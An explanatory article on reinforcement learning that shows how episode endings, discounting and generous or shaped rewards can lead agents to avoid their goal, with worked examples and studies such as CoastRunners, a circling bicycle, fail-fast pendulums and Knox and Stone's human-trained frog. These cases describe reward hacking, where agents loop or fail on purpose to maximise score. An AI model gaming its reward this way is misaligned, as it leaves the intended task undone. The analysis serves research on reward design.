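# How Ending an Episode Can Teach a Reinforcement Learning Agent to Avoid Its Goal

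## Episodes, rewards and what an ending means to a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores of its behaviour. Everything the agent acts upon is called the environment. The method has produced agents that play Go and video games and control walking robots, and it is now a large part of how language models are trained. Training usually divides the agent's experience into episodes. Each episode, such as a game, a trip through a maze or a conversation with a user, runs from a starting situation to an ending. Very often the episode ends when the agent completes its task.

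This habit is convenient and mostly harmless. But an agent that can collect reward for as long as an episode lasts gives up further reward by finishing, and under some reward rules it learns to circle, wait or keep working just short of its goal. The cause is the arithmetic a learning algorithm performs when an episode ends.

### A robot and a charging dock

A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid, and a charging dock is in the top-right cell. The robot's **state**, the information it uses to choose an action, is the cell it occupies. Its **actions** are moves up, down, left and right. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a **reward**, a number set by a rule that the designer wrote. The reward is −1 for each move that doesn't reach the dock, to represent the battery charge used, and +10 for the move that does. At first the robot has no information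 about where the dock is or what its moves do. It learns a **policy**, a rule that selects an action in each state (or assigns each action a probability).

Training pushes the policy towards a high **return**, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. Later rewards usually count for less. A **discount factor**, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

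G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The shortest route to the dock takes four moves. Call the cells along it A, B, C and D, with A the starting cell and D the one beside the dock. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +10, so with γ = 0.9 the return from A is

G = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

A detour of six moves brings five penalties before the +10, and its return is only 1.81. The direct route wins.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never stops, and it favours early rewards, which generally encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. This encouragement can be weak. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* instead interprets a discount of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance,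 at every step, that the agent leaves the game. On this reading, every discounted task carries a risk of ending that is the same for every move, whereas in the dock example the robot's own moves cause the ending.

The **value** of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. On the direct route, each state's value depends only on the next reward and the next state's value, so we can work backwards. D is worth 10, C is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, as before.

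### What the algorithm does at the dock

The robot cannot work backwards like this, since it does not know the route in advance. It could wait until the trip is over and add up what it received. Many algorithms instead adjust their estimates after every single move, using the recursion just shown. If the robot leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the one-step update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

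V is the current table of estimates, and α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves them. The target, r + γV(s′), is part real reward and part estimate. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called **bootstrapping**.

When the move ends the episode, the second part of the target disappears:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r − V(s) ].

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. On its first trip along the direct route, the robot collects three penalties, and the estimates for A, B and C each drop to −0.5. The last move has the target 10, so the estimate for D rises to 5. On the second trip, the target for C is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, which raises its estimate to 1.5. With each trip, the reward at the dock affects the estimate one cell further back along the route.

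The dock is a **terminal state**. By convention, it is also an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always yields zero reward, so its value is exactly zero. This value comes from the designer's assumption that nothing after docking counts. The robot doesn't learn it from experience, and the algorithm never tests the assumption.

In practice, a person or a program puts the robot back in cell A for another trip after it docks. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) represents this by replacing the imaginary absorbing state with a transition straight back to the start, and setting the discount to zero for that one transition. The target of the robot's last move becomes 10 + 0 × 4.58 = 10. Had the discount stayed at 0.9, the target would have been 10 + 0.9 × 4.58 = 14.12, with the extra 4.12 coming from the next trip. Some algorithms also keep a fading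 record of recently visited states, so that a new reward can adjust several earlier estimates at once. The zero discount clears that record too, so the robot's actions in one episode get no credit for rewards in the next. Docking sooner lets the robot start its next trip sooner, but its learning targets don't include that advantage.

### Termination, truncation and reset

People say "the episode ended" of three different events.

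**Termination** is an ending that belongs to the task, such as reaching the dock or breaking down on the way. The algorithm values everything afterwards at zero. **Truncation** is an ending imposed from outside the task, typically by a time limit that exists only to organise training. The robot could have carried on and earned more, so the algorithm should still bootstrap from the state the robot was in when time ran out. A **reset** moves the agent or its environment back to a starting state, which does not by itself imply anything about the value of later rewards.

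The three usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard software interface between agents and environments, reported a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that most users treated every "done" alike, which caused errors in the learned values. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Gym's successor, which reports termination and truncation separately and has its own command for resets.

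Each event can also happen alone:

- *Termination alone.* The robot reaches the dock and the algorithm records a terminal state, but nobody moves the robot. The next episode starts from the dock, with an errand elsewhere on the floor.
- *Truncation alone.* After 50 moves the training program closes one record and opens another, to keep its batches of data the same size. The robot stays put. If its last move took it from B to C, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, exactly what it would have been in mid-episode.
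- *Reset alone.* The robot gets tangled in a cable, and a person carries it back to A. The algorithm treats the carry as one more move, at a cost of, say, 10, and goes on counting. The target is −10 + 0.9 × 4.58 = −5.88. Had the tangle been a termination with the same penalty, the target would have been −10.

Termination without a reset occurs in research on Atari games. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, describes a technique called Life Loss that inserts an artificial episode boundary into the stored experience whenever the player loses a life, although the game continues. This helps in some of the simpler games but hurts in others, in particular because rewards after the boundary are left out of the sum, so the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that researchers who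 ended training episodes this way still ran their evaluations to the end of the game, and it recommends using only the "game over" signal. Resets can also occur without termination. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) treats resets as ordinary transitions with an extra penalty, and gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that requests to be carried back to its charging dock when it is trapped by cables.

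Whether an ending is a termination or a truncation depends on how the designer defines the task, not on the robot's motion. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot's fall as a termination and its leaving the permitted area as a truncation. A time limit can be either. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that really last a fixed period, where the limit is part of the environment and the agent needs to observe the time remaining, from tasks of indefinite length, where the limit only diversifies the agent's experience.

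The choice between termination and truncation changes how the agent behaves. Towers and colleagues imagine a race over a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the learner counts no reward after it, so it loses nothing by driving in a way that would crash the car just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, the learner drives as though the race continued, which is safer but earns less within the set laps.

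### Why designers use episodes

One reason is to control where the agent's experience begins. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, gives the example of a backflip. A character that always starts from a standing position must learn to jump before it can experience a landing, and until it can land, jumping only lowers its return. The method therefore starts each episode at a random moment in the recorded movement, sometimes in mid-air, so the character experiences the rewarding parts of the flip long before it can reach them on its own.

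Another reason to end episodes early is to keep the agent from spending time in hopeless situations. Early in training, a simulated walker falls constantly. *DeepMimic* ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground, since otherwise the data would consist largely of a character struggling on the floor. Recent papers still use such rules. *InterMimic* (2025), on simulated people handling objects, found training less effective without its rule for stopping early. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) ends an episode if the robot falls, if a hand or ankle is more than 25 centimetres higher or lower than in the movement it should copy, or if the robot completes the movement.

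If an episode ends whenever the agent falls, the agent has little chance to learn to get up. *Stubborn* (2026) criticizes earlier work on humanoid robots for this and ends episodes after failures only with some probability. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) sets aside some training environments in which a fallen robot has three seconds to recover before the episode ends.

Episodes also make progress easy to measure, because researchers can compare scores per game or per trip. However, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns against measuring the amount of training in episodes, because their length differs from game to game. A time limit also keeps an agent from wandering forever.

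Much of this benefit comes from the reset, not from the zero that accompanies it. Wan and colleagues showed this with a simulated swimming robot. They added rare random resets without treating them as endings, so rewards after a reset still counted. For one algorithm, the learned policy's margin over random behaviour grew almost fifteenfold. Without resets, one of the robot's joint angles had drifted further and further from values the agent had encountered before. The resets kept returning it to familiar values.

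Giving zero reward after an episode ends can also be useful. *DeepMimic* rewards every moment of good imitation and gives nothing after a fall. It lists this among the advantages of ending episodes early, since the lost reward discourages falling. In this case, the designer wants the agent to avoid the ending because it marks a failure.

### The continuing task

A task that divides into episodes is an **episodic task**. In a **continuing task**, the interaction is one unbroken stream and all rewards count, including those that follow a success or a reset. Some problems are continuing by nature, and Wan and colleagues name inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management, where nobody can return the world to its starting state. Physical robots can be reset, but *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this takes human effort or special engineering.

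The charging robot fits either description. If docking leads straight back to cell A, as in White's version, but the discount stays at 0.9 throughout, the robot repeats the same four-move trip for ever. The value of A must then satisfy V = 4.58 + 0.9⁴V, which gives about 13.32. The value of D, one move from the dock, rises from 10 to about 21.99. The cells, moves and rewards are unchanged, but docking is worth more than twice as much because further rewards now follow it. Learning without episodes has its own difficulties, and most researchers still train agents in episodes.

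With the rewards used so far, the difference matters little. Every move that doesn't reach the dock brings a penalty and reaching it brings a large reward, so the robot goes to the dock under either description. But designers often reward an agent along the way, for progress, for good form or simply for staying upright. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends those rewards, which can affect what the agent learns to do.

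## When finishing the task costs the agent reward

Suppose the robot's designer replaces the penalty for moving with a reward of 1.2 points for every step on which the robot stays upright without docking. Docking still earns 10 points and ends the episode, and γ is still 0.9. The robot is in cell D, one move from the dock. It can dock and get 10 points, or drive gently into the wall, which leaves it upright and still in D, and get 1.2.

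A reward of 10 is more than the 1.2 the robot can get on a single step, but the robot receives the 10 only once and gets nothing afterward. It can collect the 1.2 again on every later step.

### Finish at once or never

Write B for the reward at the goal, r for the reward per step of the loop, and k for the number of steps the robot loops before it docks. Its return is

G(k) = r + γr + … + γᵏ⁻¹r + γᵏB.

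The loop rewards form a geometric series with the sum r(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

G(k) = r/(1 − γ) + γᵏ [ B − r/(1 − γ) ].

The value of looping forever is r/(1 − γ). The delay k appears only in γᵏ, which shrinks as k grows. If B is larger than the value of looping forever, the bracket is positive, so any delay lowers the return and the best k is zero. If B is smaller, the bracket is negative, so every further delay raises the return and the robot does best by never docking. No value of r makes looping for a while and then docking better than both docking immediately and never docking.

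In the example, looping forever gives a return of 1.2/0.1 = 12. Docking at once gives 10, docking after five loops gives 10.82, and docking after ten gives 11.30. Each extra loop before docking raises the return towards 12, so the best policy never docks.

The choice is all or nothing because a loop returns the robot to the situation it started from. Waiting one step earns r and postpones B by one step, which costs (1 − γ)B. If that trade pays once, it pays every time. The robot therefore finishes only if

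B > r/(1 − γ).

The higher the discount factor, the larger the reward for finishing must be. With r = 0.1, it must exceed 1 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent weigh distant consequences more may therefore have to multiply the reward for finishing by ten. At γ = 1, the return is kr + B, which grows without limit as k increases, so no finite B is enough. The theory of undiscounted tasks usually rules this case out by assumption. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, list the condition that every policy reaches the absorbing state with probability 1, which a robot that loops forever violates.

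Loops of several steps work the same way. In Klassen's example, a row of four cells leads to a goal worth 100 points, and each move loses 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step back now loses 1 point and a step forward gains 2, so going back and forth gains a point every two moves. This is a **positive circuit**, a repeatable loop whose total reward is above zero. The name comes from Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), which studied the problem with human trainers. Without discounting, the reward from circling eventually exceeds the 100 points for reaching the goal. With discounting, circling forever from the last cell is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which is about 49 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999. Both settings are common, but the agent finishes the task only when γ is below about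 0.995.

If the loop is far from the goal, we can replace B with the discounted sum of the rewards the agent would collect on the way to the goal, including the final one. Distance makes finishing less attractive. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 100 steps away is worth only about 37, so a loop giving about 0.37 per step can match it. Right beside the goal, the loop would have to give 1 per step.

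The derivation assumes that the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely without accident. Suppose each loop step carries a 1% risk of an accident that ends the episode with no further reward. The risk acts like an extra discount and lowers the effective γ from 0.999 to about 0.989. With r = 0.1, the reward needed for finishing drops from 100 to about 9. The condition also describes the best policy under the reward rule, which a real learner may not find. A robot that has never tried the loop may dock every time, even though looping would earn more.

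### With a deadline, the agent finishes late

If the robot has H steps in all and can observe how many remain, k can no longer exceed H − 1. When B is smaller than r/(1 − γ), the formula still gives the highest return for the longest possible delay. On the last step, the robot can collect either B or one more r, so it docks if B is larger.

With r = 0.1, γ = 0.99, B = 5 and H = 50, docking at once is worth 5. Never docking is worth 3.95, and looping for 49 steps before docking on the fiftieth is worth 6.94. So the robot loops beside the dock until the last step, then docks.

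The robot's behavior now depends on the size of the docking reward. If the reward is above r/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, the robot docks at once. If it is between r and r/(1 − γ), the robot docks at the last moment, and if it is below r, the robot never docks. The middle range contains exactly the rewards that are larger than the reward for one loop step but too small to make an agent without a deadline finish. Delay and refusal in this range have the same cause, and which one occurs depends on whether the agent has a deadline. At γ = 1 the range has no upper limit, so even a million points for docking would not make the robot dock before its last step.

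Anyone who measures only whether the agent succeeds can miss this problem. The robot in the example docks in every episode, so its success rate is 100%, and the problem shows up only in how long it takes to dock.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a paper on agents whose reward functions can change, has an example in which the best policy for a short episode is to stay until the final step and then go. In the paper, a horizon of H steps can mean either the length of the episode, as above, or how far ahead an agent plans during a longer task. Under the second meaning, the charging robot would again never dock. At each step, its best plan for the next 50 steps is to loop 49 times and then dock. The robot carries out the first step of this plan, makes a new plan for the next 50 steps, and loops again, so the planned docking is always 49 steps away.

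### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward raises the undiscounted return of an episode of T steps by cT. If episodes differ in length, this favours long ones when c is positive and short ones when c is negative, even though every action's reward changes by the same amount.

We can see this with the robot's original rewards, −1 per move and +10 for the last one:

| Route from A to the dock | Original return | With 1 added to each reward | With 2 added to each reward |
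|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 6 moves | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 20 moves | −9 | 11 | 31 |

With the original rewards, the shortest route is best. Adding 1 to every reward makes all routes equal, and adding 2 makes the longest one best, even though the reward for docking rises from 10 to 12. Discounting raises the constant needed to make the robot avoid the dock. By the condition above, the constant must exceed 1 at γ = 1, about 1.11 at γ = 0.99 and about 2.22 at γ = 0.9.

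*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change the best policies if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. The constant then adds the same amount to every trajectory. Fixed-horizon tasks, in which every episode lasts the same number of steps, have this property, and so do continuing tasks. Tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal usually don't.

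This matters most when the reward function is learned rather than written by hand. Researchers often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. A common model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If both clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward raises both sums by the same amount, so the answers contain no information about the constant. The fitted reward function still includes some value for it, and in an episodic task this value can determine whether the agent finishes. The 2022 paper reports that the problem arose "dramatically" in its own experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds a similar problem in a related method, where an arbitrary shift can change whether termination is desirable. It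 suggests that this may partly explain why so many researchers in the field give all their tasks a fixed length.

An agent can learn some tasks from little more than the sign of its reward. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, gives two standard test problems as examples. In MountainCar, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the episode ends when it does, so any constant negative reward teaches the car to finish as soon as it can. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the cart to keep the pole up. If the signs are swapped, the car has a reason to stay off the summit and the cart has a reason to drop the pole.

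### When a quick failure costs least

If every step carries a penalty and failure ends the episode, a pole-balancing agent can stop the penalties by dropping the pole. This is the reverse of goal avoidance, in which the agent prolongs the episode to keep collecting reward.

Suppose a robot is 25 moves from its dock and next to an open stairwell. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the docking move, which gives +10. Falling down the stairs also gives −1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the total reward is −24 + 10 = −14 for docking and −1 for falling. In general, if each step has a penalty of c and success has a reward of B, failing after m steps gives more total reward than succeeding after n steps when c(n − m) is larger than B plus the penalty for failing. The exact threshold depends on whether the step penalty also applies to the last step of each episode. In this example,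 docking would be better only if the total reward for falling were below −14.

Even that may be too little early in training. A robot that has never reached the dock has no evidence of a reward there. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever with a penalty of 1 per step is worth −100, so until the robot discovers the dock, any fall with a penalty of less than 100 looks better than continuing.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this on a simulated double pendulum that an agent must keep upright. The original rewards are positive, so Kobayashi made a second version with all negative rewards by subtracting 10, the largest reward available on any step. Two learning algorithms each trained on both versions for 2,000 episodes, in 12 separate runs, with the value after a fall set to zero as usual. With negative rewards, the agents learned to repeat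 the same failure. In one simulator, the mean scores were about 5,500 and 8,700 with positive rewards and about 36 for both algorithms with negative ones, with little variation between runs. In a second simulator, they were about 8,300 and 7,500 with positive rewards and 140 with negative ones.

A real robot behaved similarly. Its five motorised joints hung in a chain from a bar, and its task was to swing with all of them in step. The rewards were always negative, and an episode counted as a failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. Each method had only three training runs, but the result agrees with the simulations.

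Kobayashi treats the value of zero after a failure as an overestimate, and writes that shifting the rewards should not change the best policy. That is true when episodes have a fixed length, but the pendulum's episode is shorter if it falls sooner. Under the shifted rewards, falling quickly can be the best policy, and then even an algorithm with perfectly accurate values would choose it.

Kobayashi also looked for the opposite effect in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. In one of the two simulators, both algorithms did worse with positive rewards, and he suggests that the arm may have kept exploring instead of settling at the target. This is weaker evidence of goal avoidance because the pattern didn't appear in the other simulator, and because the setup assigned zero value after a time limit, which could have affected learning by itself.

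### What counts as goal avoidance

**Goal avoidance** is learned behaviour in which an agent can complete its task but doesn't, because completing it would lower its return. Several other problems produce the same observable behaviour.

The agent may never have found the goal. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that this happens too rarely for an agent to learn from it, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. They resemble our robot waiting beside the dock, but nothing suggests that they could have won the game. We can test for this difference by starting an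 agent one step from the goal and continuing training. The agent should learn to finish if it had merely failed to find the goal, or to stay out if finishing lowers its return.

The agent may also have learned the wrong goal. If the dock was in the top-right corner throughout training, the robot may have learned to go to that corner, and it will still go there after someone moves the dock. It misses the dock even though docking would have earned it more reward. In goal avoidance, not finishing earns more, so we can tell the two problems apart by comparing the returns of finishing and not finishing under the reward rule used in training.

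The hardest case to distinguish from goal avoidance is a reward loop that would give just as much reward if the task had no ending. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a small boat-race world with a square track around a wall. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow adds 3. An agent trained on these rewards learns to step on and off a single tile, collecting the 3 points repeatedly without going round the track. But the track has no finish line, and episodes stop after at most 200 steps. Circling the track properly wouldn't end the episode any sooner, so the boat loops because the reward rule rewards the wrong movement, not because it is avoiding an ending.

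One way to test for this is to let the agent keep receiving reward after it reaches the goal. If it now finishes the task, it had been avoiding the goal because reaching it ended the episode, but if it keeps looping, it was attracted to the loop itself.

Dharna and colleagues describe agents that fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging enemies, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents learned to wound enemy units, let their shields recover and wound them again, even when they could have destroyed them. Killing a unit ends the reward it can provide, so the agents had the same incentive as at the dock, whether or not the kill also ended the episode.

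### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known reward loop comes from CoastRunners, a browser game about a boat race. Human players generally try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

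The trained agent found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored more than was possible by completing the course normally. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The CoastRunners example matches the charging robot only if crossing the finish line ended the episode, and OpenAI's account doesn't report whether it did. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which introduced the software that ran the game, describes a program that read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as reward. The post's sample code also receives a "done" signal, but the post doesn't specify what triggered it in CoastRunners.

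If crossing the line ended the episode, a boat that finished gave up all the targets it could have hit afterwards. Part of the 20% difference in the published scores might then reflect longer play, because a player who finished would stop scoring at the line, while the boat in the lagoon could go on until some outside limit stopped it. If crossing the line did not end the episode, finishing merely earned too little reward, and CoastRunners belongs with the boat-race grid.

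The condition derived earlier covers both possibilities because it only compares the value of the loop with the value of leaving it. We can't tell from the record how much of the difference came from the ending, or whether this agent could have finished the race. CoastRunners is therefore clear evidence that a repeatable reward can displace a task, but only possible evidence of goal avoidance. Dharna and colleagues add that the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon.

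Such loops were common in games. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which introduced a collection of more than a thousand games for research, reports many games in which agents kept collecting points instead of completing the mission. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters got stuck in endless loops that earned rewards quickly. This report also attributes the behavior to the scoring and doesn't examine the endings.

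### The circling bicycle

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an older case, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm say that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

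On each lap, the bicycle spent about half its time approaching the goal, which earned reward, and half moving away, which carried no penalty, so the lap was a positive circuit. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the extra rewards. They proposed a form that, as Wiewiora (2003) notes, prevents any cycle from bringing a net benefit.

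It is less clear whether the bicycle was avoiding its goal. Suppose, roughly, that it earned one point for every metre it gained on a distant goal and lost nothing for metres it gave back. On a circle of radius R, it would ride 2πR metres per lap and gain 2R on the half that approaches the goal, so circling would earn 1/π, or about 0.32 points per metre ridden. Riding straight would earn one point per metre until the bicycle arrived. If arrival ended the episode and brought no bonus, circling would earn more in total once the bicycle had ridden a little more than three times the direct distance to the goal, provided that discounting was slight.

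But an even better policy under these rewards is to ride straight until the goal is near and then circle there. The bicycle in the experiment circled around its starting point instead. If the episode ended at the goal, that could explain why the bicycle never arrived, but not why it stayed so far away, when riding straight would have earned about three times as much reward per metre. Either the actual rewards differed from this simple rule, or the agent had found a circuit that earned reward and had not yet learned that riding straight earned more. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually solve the combined task, so their method was able to reach the goal.

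## Agents trained by generous human teachers

The boat and the bicycle both went in circles, but neither case shows whether the agent was avoiding the end of the episode. Experiments by Knox and Stone come much closer to answering this. People watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it, and the agent had no other source of reward. This kind of teaching is attractive because it requires no programming skill, but it also means that nobody has worked out beforehand how much reward a loop will bring.

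### Teachers give more reward than punishment

Knox and Stone started from a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which 18 people taught an agent a task with a goal. In the first quarter of the session, when an agent usually performs worst, 16 of the 18 gave more rewards than punishments. Over the whole session, 69.8% of signals were positive. Knox and Stone then checked records from their own earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive the mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, one gave equal amounts of reward and punishment in total, and the other 45 gave more reward, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines in a game.

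Recent studies find the same tendency. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in its place. The arm failed in half of the recordings. Participants could press a key for praise or criticism at any moment, and on average they gave 1.71 positive signals for every negative one. When the robot had a face with large, baby-like eyes, the ratio was 2.65. The difference between the two faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but participants gave more praise than criticism with both. Some of the praise may have been for good movements within a failed attempt.

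Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality alongside a robot that carried the crates. One group answered a prompt after every third delivery about whether the robot had kept enough distance, and on average 93% of the answers were positive. The other group chose when to give feedback, and 78% of theirs was positive. The prompted answers also matched less closely how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. Part of the praise was accurate, since the robot always stopped before a collision, but people may also have been more approving because the prompts appeared just as the robot finished a job. How generous people are therefore seems to depend on how researchers collect their feedback.

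### From key presses to a reward function

People react a fraction of a second late and don't respond to every move, so raw key presses make a poor reward signal. TAMER, a method Knox and Stone had developed earlier, uses the presses to fit a function that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. The agent treats these predictions as its reward. Each press counts as +1 or −1, and several quick presses add up to a stronger signal. In the maze experiments described below, the program credited each press to whatever the agent was doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.

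The higher the discount factor, γ, the more weight the agent gives to rewards it expects later. At γ = 0, it ignores them and picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for every move towards the goal and takes away half a point for every move back. An agent one move from the goal gets 1 point for finishing, because the episode then ends. Stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.39 points at γ = 0.7, 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99, so an agent with a low discount factor finishes. To make finishing the better choice at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give the last move about 25 times the usual reward, by pressing a key about 25 times in roughly a second.

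Designers who write a reward function by hand rarely use a γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that every earlier project on human reward had discounted more heavily than usual, mostly with a γ between 0 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its weight. The experiments give a reason for this heavier discounting, at least in episodic tasks.

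### More reward and worse driving

For the first experiment, Knox and Stone froze the reward functions that TAMER had learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers. They then had a standard learning algorithm maximise each one at fifteen discount factors. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 reward functions, the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with all 19, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

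At γ = 1, these agents drove well early in training, then rapidly got worse until they stopped reaching the top. This closely fits the definition of goal avoidance, because the agents could reach the goal but earned more reward by not reaching it.

One weakness is that the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0. Such an agent responds to each reward immediately, and the trainers may have adapted their feedback to that. They might have taught a far-sighted agent differently.

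### A robot frog in a maze

The second experiment removed this weakness by having people train agents at the discount factor under test. Knox and Stone recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze as fast as possible. The maze had 30 cells, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The trainers first steered the frog themselves, then practised teaching it. To encourage good teaching, Knox and Stone paid 25% more to trainers whose frogs ranked in the better half.

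The frog's program had a complete map of the maze. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times between moves, so the frog did almost exactly what would maximise its return under the current reward function. If it failed, the likely cause was the objective rather than poor planning.

The 42 trainers worked in groups of 7 to 10, each group with one of five discount factors (γ). A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or had made 300 moves. Success fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer frogs reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.03), and the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was larger (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant.

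Knox and Stone compared the total reward each trainer gave with the total punishment. At every discount factor, the frogs that never reached the water had all received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the frogs that did. The ratio separating the two groups was lower at higher discount factors, so far-sighted frogs failed with less generous trainers. If the frogs had simply been slow learners, we would expect those that failed to have received less praise.

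At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Knox and Stone suspect that the groups with high discount factors differ because their generous trainers failed and other trainers became stricter when praise didn't help.

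Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned reward functions for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3%). Half of the trainers who mostly punished had still created one. For the seven reward functions without a circuit, the trainer had given less than 0.63 points of reward for each point of punishment.

None of those seven trainers had worked with a frog at γ = 0, so all ten trainers in that group had created a positive circuit, although their frogs were the most successful. A frog that considers only the next reward doesn't add up the rewards from a loop. The count of 35 is the number of frogs that would avoid the water if they maximised undiscounted reward, not necessarily the number that did so in the experiment.

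### Why teachers reward loops

Generosity makes loops more likely, but people also create them without it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to train simulated dogs. On a three-by-three grid like the charging robot's, the dogs had to follow a path around a garden to a house. Each person saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Rewards and punishments nearly balanced, averaging −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop of moves with a positive total reward.

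In one such six-step circuit, the dog earns praise for each of three steps along the path, gets two scoldings as it cuts back through the garden, then earns praise again for leaving the garden. A full lap brought an average net reward of 1.20. Most people knew enough to see the problem, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no response at all.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that its last move was right, not as a reward for it to accumulate. This pattern was clear in 15 of the participants. Another 16 rewarded any step on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect praise just by walking back and forth.

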